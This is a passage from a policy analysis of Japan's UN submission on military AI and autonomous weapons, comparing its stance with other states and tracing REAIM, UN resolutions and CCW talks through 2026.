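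Japan's submission takes the less disputed position, which makes its principle easier for other governments to accept but also easier to satisfy. The analyst who has less than a minute per site is involved in the decision and can be held accountable for it afterwards, but few people would say the analyst has meaningful control.

Japan uses the word "control" more freely at home. The ministry's explanation of B-1 calls for "appropriate control by the operator", and the Basic Policy promises research on AI that people can control. Japan is therefore unlikely to oppose control itself. It may be reluctant to use the word more widely at the UN because it is wary of how others would interpret an undefined standard, since it also warned that singling out particular AI technologies could discourage civilian innovation.

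Mexico warned about the word "responsible" and also insisted on linking responsibility to legality and accountability. Japan makes that link by placing international law and accountability beside responsible use. Mexico wrote that "responsibility for the use of force must never be transferred to machines", which is very close to Japan's sentence from 2024. But Mexico uses the idea to argue for a binding treaty that guarantees meaningful human control, and it wants people to make every decision to deploy, activate or override an armed system.

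The Red Cross agrees with Japan that AI should support human decisions, and accepts that careful use might reduce the danger to civilians. But it asks for more than Japan does. It says AI outputs "can inform but must not displace the need for legal determinations", so an officer has to decide whether an attack is lawful and can't simply approve what the software suggests. It also recommends limits on operational use and reviews after military action, which Japan's guideline does not cover.

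Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation with Japanese roots, argued that responsibility can be hard to assign when an AI system picks the wrong target, because nobody may be able to tell whether the fault lies in the training data, the algorithm or the way the force used it. The organisation also argued that faster decisions leave less room for meaningful human control. The ministry partly addresses the first problem by requiring records of data and algorithms and a named person who must account for them. For a low-risk tool, though, the project office itself checks that those records exist.

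Some critics reject the whole approach of promoting "responsible use". Stop Killer Robots called the principles states had adopted so far "too weak and vague" to prevent civilian harm. ICRAC argued that if AI-enabled targeting turns out to violate international law, armed forces must not use AI for targeting at all. Japan's guideline partly addresses this criticism, because the ministry can cancel a project before it starts, but only if it has already recognised the project as affecting a destructive function.

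### The guideline in use

The ministry labelled the guideline version 1 and called it a "living document" that it would update. The ministry decides case by case how to treat projects already under way, so they do not automatically go through the whole procedure. This exception could apply to at least three of the four projects pictured in the ministry's summary, which had started before the guideline appeared.

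The clearest example of the guideline in use is a call for proposals that the ministry opened on 6 August 2026. It seeks AI for uncrewed aircraft that will fly with Japan's next fighter, at a guide price of about 602 million yen. The ministry cites the guideline and takes as its premise that humans will exercise an appropriate level of judgement and that the aircraft will operate within a responsible chain of command.

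It then acknowledges that this may not always work in practice. Commanders may take an unpredictable amount of time to decide, and bad weather or enemy jamming may delay or block their orders. The ministry therefore wants aircraft that can respond sensibly before a person has decided, cope with situations missing from their training, and explain their reasons to a pilot in ordinary language. One condition for bidders is that they can develop software that can assess the situation and choose actions autonomously in air combat with medium-range missiles.

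The developers have until March 2029 to produce results for the aircraft's later design. Much of this autonomy could comply with the guideline if the aircraft only manoeuvred, avoided threats or kept formation while waiting for an order. But the ministry does not say in the call which actions must wait for a person, or whether an aircraft that has lost its link may launch a missile.

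## What international rules did Japan want, and what has happened since?

The R&D Guideline applies only to Japan's own projects. Part III of the submission covers what states should do together, and Japan asks for fairly little. It wants states to keep talking, be more open about their policies and join two voluntary initiatives that Japan already supports. It does not request a treaty on military AI or a new UN process, though it doesn't say it would oppose either.

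Japan wants a "flexible, balanced and realistic" approach so that governance can keep pace with the technology. It believes that work on responsible military use can go on without hampering research. But it warns that "discussions problematizing specific AI technologies" could hold back civilian innovation. For example, if diplomats began to treat image recognition as a weapons technology, a company that makes software for reading hospital scans might lose investors, even if no government had passed a rule against its product.

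States can address that worry by restricting how a technology is used rather than the technology itself. For example, a rule that an operator must approve every strike on a person would not restrict the hospital software. UN document A/80/78 records a call for rules based on how armed forces apply AI, not on the technology itself. Peru argued in its reply that safeguards against military misuse need not hinder research in other fields.

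Japan says openness about military AI reduces risk and helps countries work together. It does not suggest a format or timetable, or anyone to check what governments publish. Pakistan was more specific, proposing regular reports by the Secretary-General on military AI capabilities, using information that states volunteer, and raising the possibility of a UN register. Japan also offers to help narrow the gap in knowledge between countries, mainly by exchanging good practices and lessons learned.

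Japan wants more states to join two initiatives, the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration. The REAIM summits bring governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners, and the organisers have held regional meetings in Singapore, Kenya, Türkiye, Chile and the Netherlands. The Political Declaration is for governments, which have used it to compare how they carry out its measures. Austria and Germany have led its working group on oversight.

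Russia was never likely to join the summits. It called them divisive in its reply to the UN, and the organisers had not invited it because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

### Why go slowly?

In a January 2025 briefing on LAWS, Japan's disarmament delegation explained the country's reasoning more fully, arguing that rules will be effective only if states make them by consensus and the major countries take part, including those with advanced technology. A ban that none of the main producers had joined would change little on the battlefield. Japan therefore wants the LAWS talks to stay in the CCW, where the United States, Russia and China all participate and any member can block a decision.

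South Korea, one of the two lead sponsors of the 2024 resolution, made a similar case about military AI in general. It told the UN that legally binding instruments would be premature while states had no shared understanding of what responsible AI is, and that talks should "proceed incrementally". It also argued that focusing only on risks could obscure AI's benefits, such as helping soldiers tell combatants from civilians.

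I find this argument more convincing for decision-support software than for weapons. Nobody yet knows how to write a treaty article that sets how long an analyst must spend checking a suggested target, and a figure chosen today could be wrong for next year's software. A ban on weapons that nobody can control depends much less on technical detail.

The consensus rule also has a serious drawback, because it lets cautious countries hold up binding rules. Arimoto (有本, 2025), a lawyer writing in the Japanese *CISTEC Journal*, says this happened in the CCW and led the General Assembly to take up LAWS in 2023. States could go further and negotiate outside the UN altogether. Bruun and colleagues cite the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as examples.

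### Binding rules and a bigger role for the UN

Pakistan wants a legally binding protocol to the CCW. It would prohibit LAWS that operate without human control or cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Pakistan valued the expert group's work, especially its 11 guiding principles from 2019, but complained that the group had moved slowly and produced principles more than concrete regulation.

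Pakistan also accepted that initiatives outside the UN can be useful, but said they lack universal participation and formal legitimacy, and that pursuing them in isolation risks fragmentation. This is a difficulty for Japan's approach, because a government that had no part in drafting a set of principles has less reason to follow them, and a voluntary text gives other states little basis for holding it to account.

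Despite their different positions on a treaty, Pakistan and Japan both want to keep LAWS in the CCW and rule out weapons beyond any human involvement or control. Pakistan also values consensus, which it says protects every state's vital security interests. It wanted existing UN bodies to deal with other military AI. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, would handle nuclear risks, and the Disarmament Commission, which all UN members belong to, would write guidelines on responsible use. As for a new working group, Pakistan said only that the Assembly might need one later.

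Austria also asked for a binding instrument, but again only on autonomous weapons. For the rest of military AI, it expected existing forums to contribute to agreed norms and standards. Both governments' demands for binding law therefore concerned weapons that the Assembly had asked states not to focus on.

Guterres wanted more from the UN than Japan had requested. In paragraph 66 of A/80/78, he recommended that states take concrete steps at the Assembly's next session towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI as a whole. Several governments suggested a dedicated process, such as a working group open to all members, while another view was that creating one would be inappropriate for now.

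### Did Japan influence the UN's summary?

The echoes of Japan's paper in the unattributed summary can't prove influence, because other governments had used much of the same language:

| Paragraph | What the summary records | Who else wrote something similar |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Some nuclear powers' commitment to human control and involvement | Chile and South Korea supported the same standard; Pakistan mentioned that some states had made such a commitment |
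| 27 | A "flexible, balanced, realistic and incremental" approach | The Netherlands used the first three words; South Korea wanted incremental talks |
| 36 | "Well-defined use cases" | Lithuania, citing the Political Declaration |
| 50 | Talks on LAWS and on military AI as complementary | The Netherlands and South Korea |

Paragraph 24 is the most likely place to find Japan's influence, because Japan specifically welcomed that commitment. Even there, another government could have supplied the reference.

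### Two statements to the Security Council

Japan spoke about military AI at the Security Council in April 2025, a week before it sent its submission, and again that September. It was more direct in April than in the submission. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador MIKANAGI Tomohiro, Deputy Permanent Representative of Japan*, delivered at an informal Council meeting, Mikanagi (2025) put compliance with international law first and said there was an "urgent need" for deeper discussion. Mikanagi also backed REAIM and the Political Declaration, and said the CCW group should keep a central role "to establish rules" for LAWS. In the submission, Japan supported only "the continuation of the discussions" in that group.

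The September statement, *Statement by Mr. AKAHORI Takeshi, Senior Deputy Minister for Foreign Affairs* (Akahori, 2025), was vaguer. It repeated the submission's language about common understanding, good practices and "realistic and practical efforts", but did not mention REAIM, the Political Declaration, the CCW, international law or human responsibility. Most of its detail was about the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan helped launch in 2023 and which includes a code of conduct for companies developing AI.

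The Council was debating all kinds of AI that day, so the omissions are weak evidence of a policy change. Japan endorsed the next REAIM document less than five months later.

### The summits and the Political Declaration lose American support

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit, postponed from September 2025, in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its document, *Pathways to Action*, was meant to start putting the principles from the first two summits into practice. According to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it also calls for cooperation to narrow regional differences in the ability to write policies and guidelines on military AI. Japan's submission had asked for much the same.

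Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the joint declaration at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. States are also to share information about national oversight where consistent with national security.

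Japan, Austria and Pakistan endorsed the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The number of endorsing countries has since grown to 45, compared with more than 60 for the Blueprint in 2024. Neither the United States nor China has endorsed the declaration, and RSIS (2026) noted that it was the first REAIM outcome without support from either.

Several people at the summit told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026). The principles themselves may therefore not have been the main obstacle.

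The United States, which led the Political Declaration effort, has suspended its work on it, Just Security reports. Like-minded countries had given the declaration considerable support, and governments can still apply its measures.

This is awkward for Japan, which had justified its approach to LAWS by saying that the technologically advanced powers needed to be included. By mid-2026 neither of its two preferred initiatives on wider military AI had active American leadership or Chinese backing. REAIM will at least continue. Kenya announced in June that it would host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, which could serve Japan's aim of involving countries that know less about the technology.

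### Resolution 80/58 and the talks in Geneva

The Netherlands and South Korea submitted a second draft resolution to the UN in autumn 2025. Its main new proposal was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, the Dutch delegate described a "gradual step by step approach" with no fixed endpoint. The sponsors thus did not propose the dedicated process Guterres had recommended, and their plan was closer to the kind of discussion Japan had asked for.

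Russia objected that the sponsors were promoting an exclusively Western idea of "responsible use". It also said states could hold the same discussion in the Disarmament Commission at no extra cost, and that the sponsors had not explained how observers would take part or who would approve the final report. Iran thought it premature to say that international law fully applies to AI. Belarus preferred existing bodies, including the CCW group.

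The First Committee adopted the draft on 6 November 2025, and in December it became General Assembly resolution 80/58. Lee's *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee* gives South Korea's count of 64 co-sponsors but does not list them or say how each country voted, so it does not show whether Japan sponsored the text as it had in 2024. Just Security reports that China voted in favour and Russia against. The United States, which had supported the first resolution, also voted against this one. It argued that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty.

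Japan abstained on a related First Committee resolution, proposed by Mexico and other countries, that called for human control and oversight in the systems that govern nuclear weapons. The committee adopted it with 115 votes in favour and eight against, including those of the United States and other nuclear-armed countries. Explaining its abstention, Japan said it had considered the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to Transcend Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

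The abstention seems inconsistent with the submission, in which Japan welcomed a very similar promise by three nuclear powers and urged others to make it. Japan may have abstained because it prefers such promises to come from the nuclear powers themselves and did not want to vote against its ally's position.

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls them the first gathering of their kind under UN auspices. Just Security reports that most states wanted a new UN process open to every country, and that many favoured an open-ended working group. Some suggested giving it specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. Such a group could do some of the work Japan had called for, although Japan had not requested that forum.

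China supported a new process. Russia attended and said it did not object to talks, provided they were inclusive, worked by consensus and involved all the big powers. The United States did not attend. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make Russia and the United States more willing to take part, since either could then block an outcome it disliked. Japan's argument for consensus in the CCW would apply here too, as would the objection that one country could block an agreement that everyone else supported.

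Timing was also a problem for the sponsors, because the First Committee would meet in October 2026, before the CCW decided what to do about LAWS in November, and many governments wanted to know that decision before committing to another process. The committee did return to autonomous weapons that autumn, when 163 states backed a resolution on them, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

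### Autonomous weapons in the CCW

Japan had wanted rules on LAWS for some time. Arimoto writes that in March 2023 Japan joined the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea in proposing draft articles that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others on the basis of international humanitarian law. Poland joined later.

Japan was more hesitant about opening negotiations. In September 2025, 42 CCW members said they were ready to negotiate an instrument based on the expert group's working text. They included France, Germany, Italy, Austria and Pakistan, but not Japan, Britain or the United States. The statement did not specify that the instrument should be binding, so doubts about a treaty can't fully explain Japan's absence. Japan may have had reservations about the text, since it wanted a narrower description of the weapons than most other states did.

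That December the General Assembly added to the pressure with its latest LAWS resolution, which called on the CCW's members to complete their work. It passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

On 21 November 2026, a day after the CCW's review conference was due to end, governments there agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The article also reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia also resisted binding rules.

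That outcome is close to what Japan wanted before the conference, which was work on rules in a forum that includes the United States and Russia. Pakistan and Austria still have no promise of the binding instrument they asked for. Because the CCW works by consensus, a single government could block the finished text.
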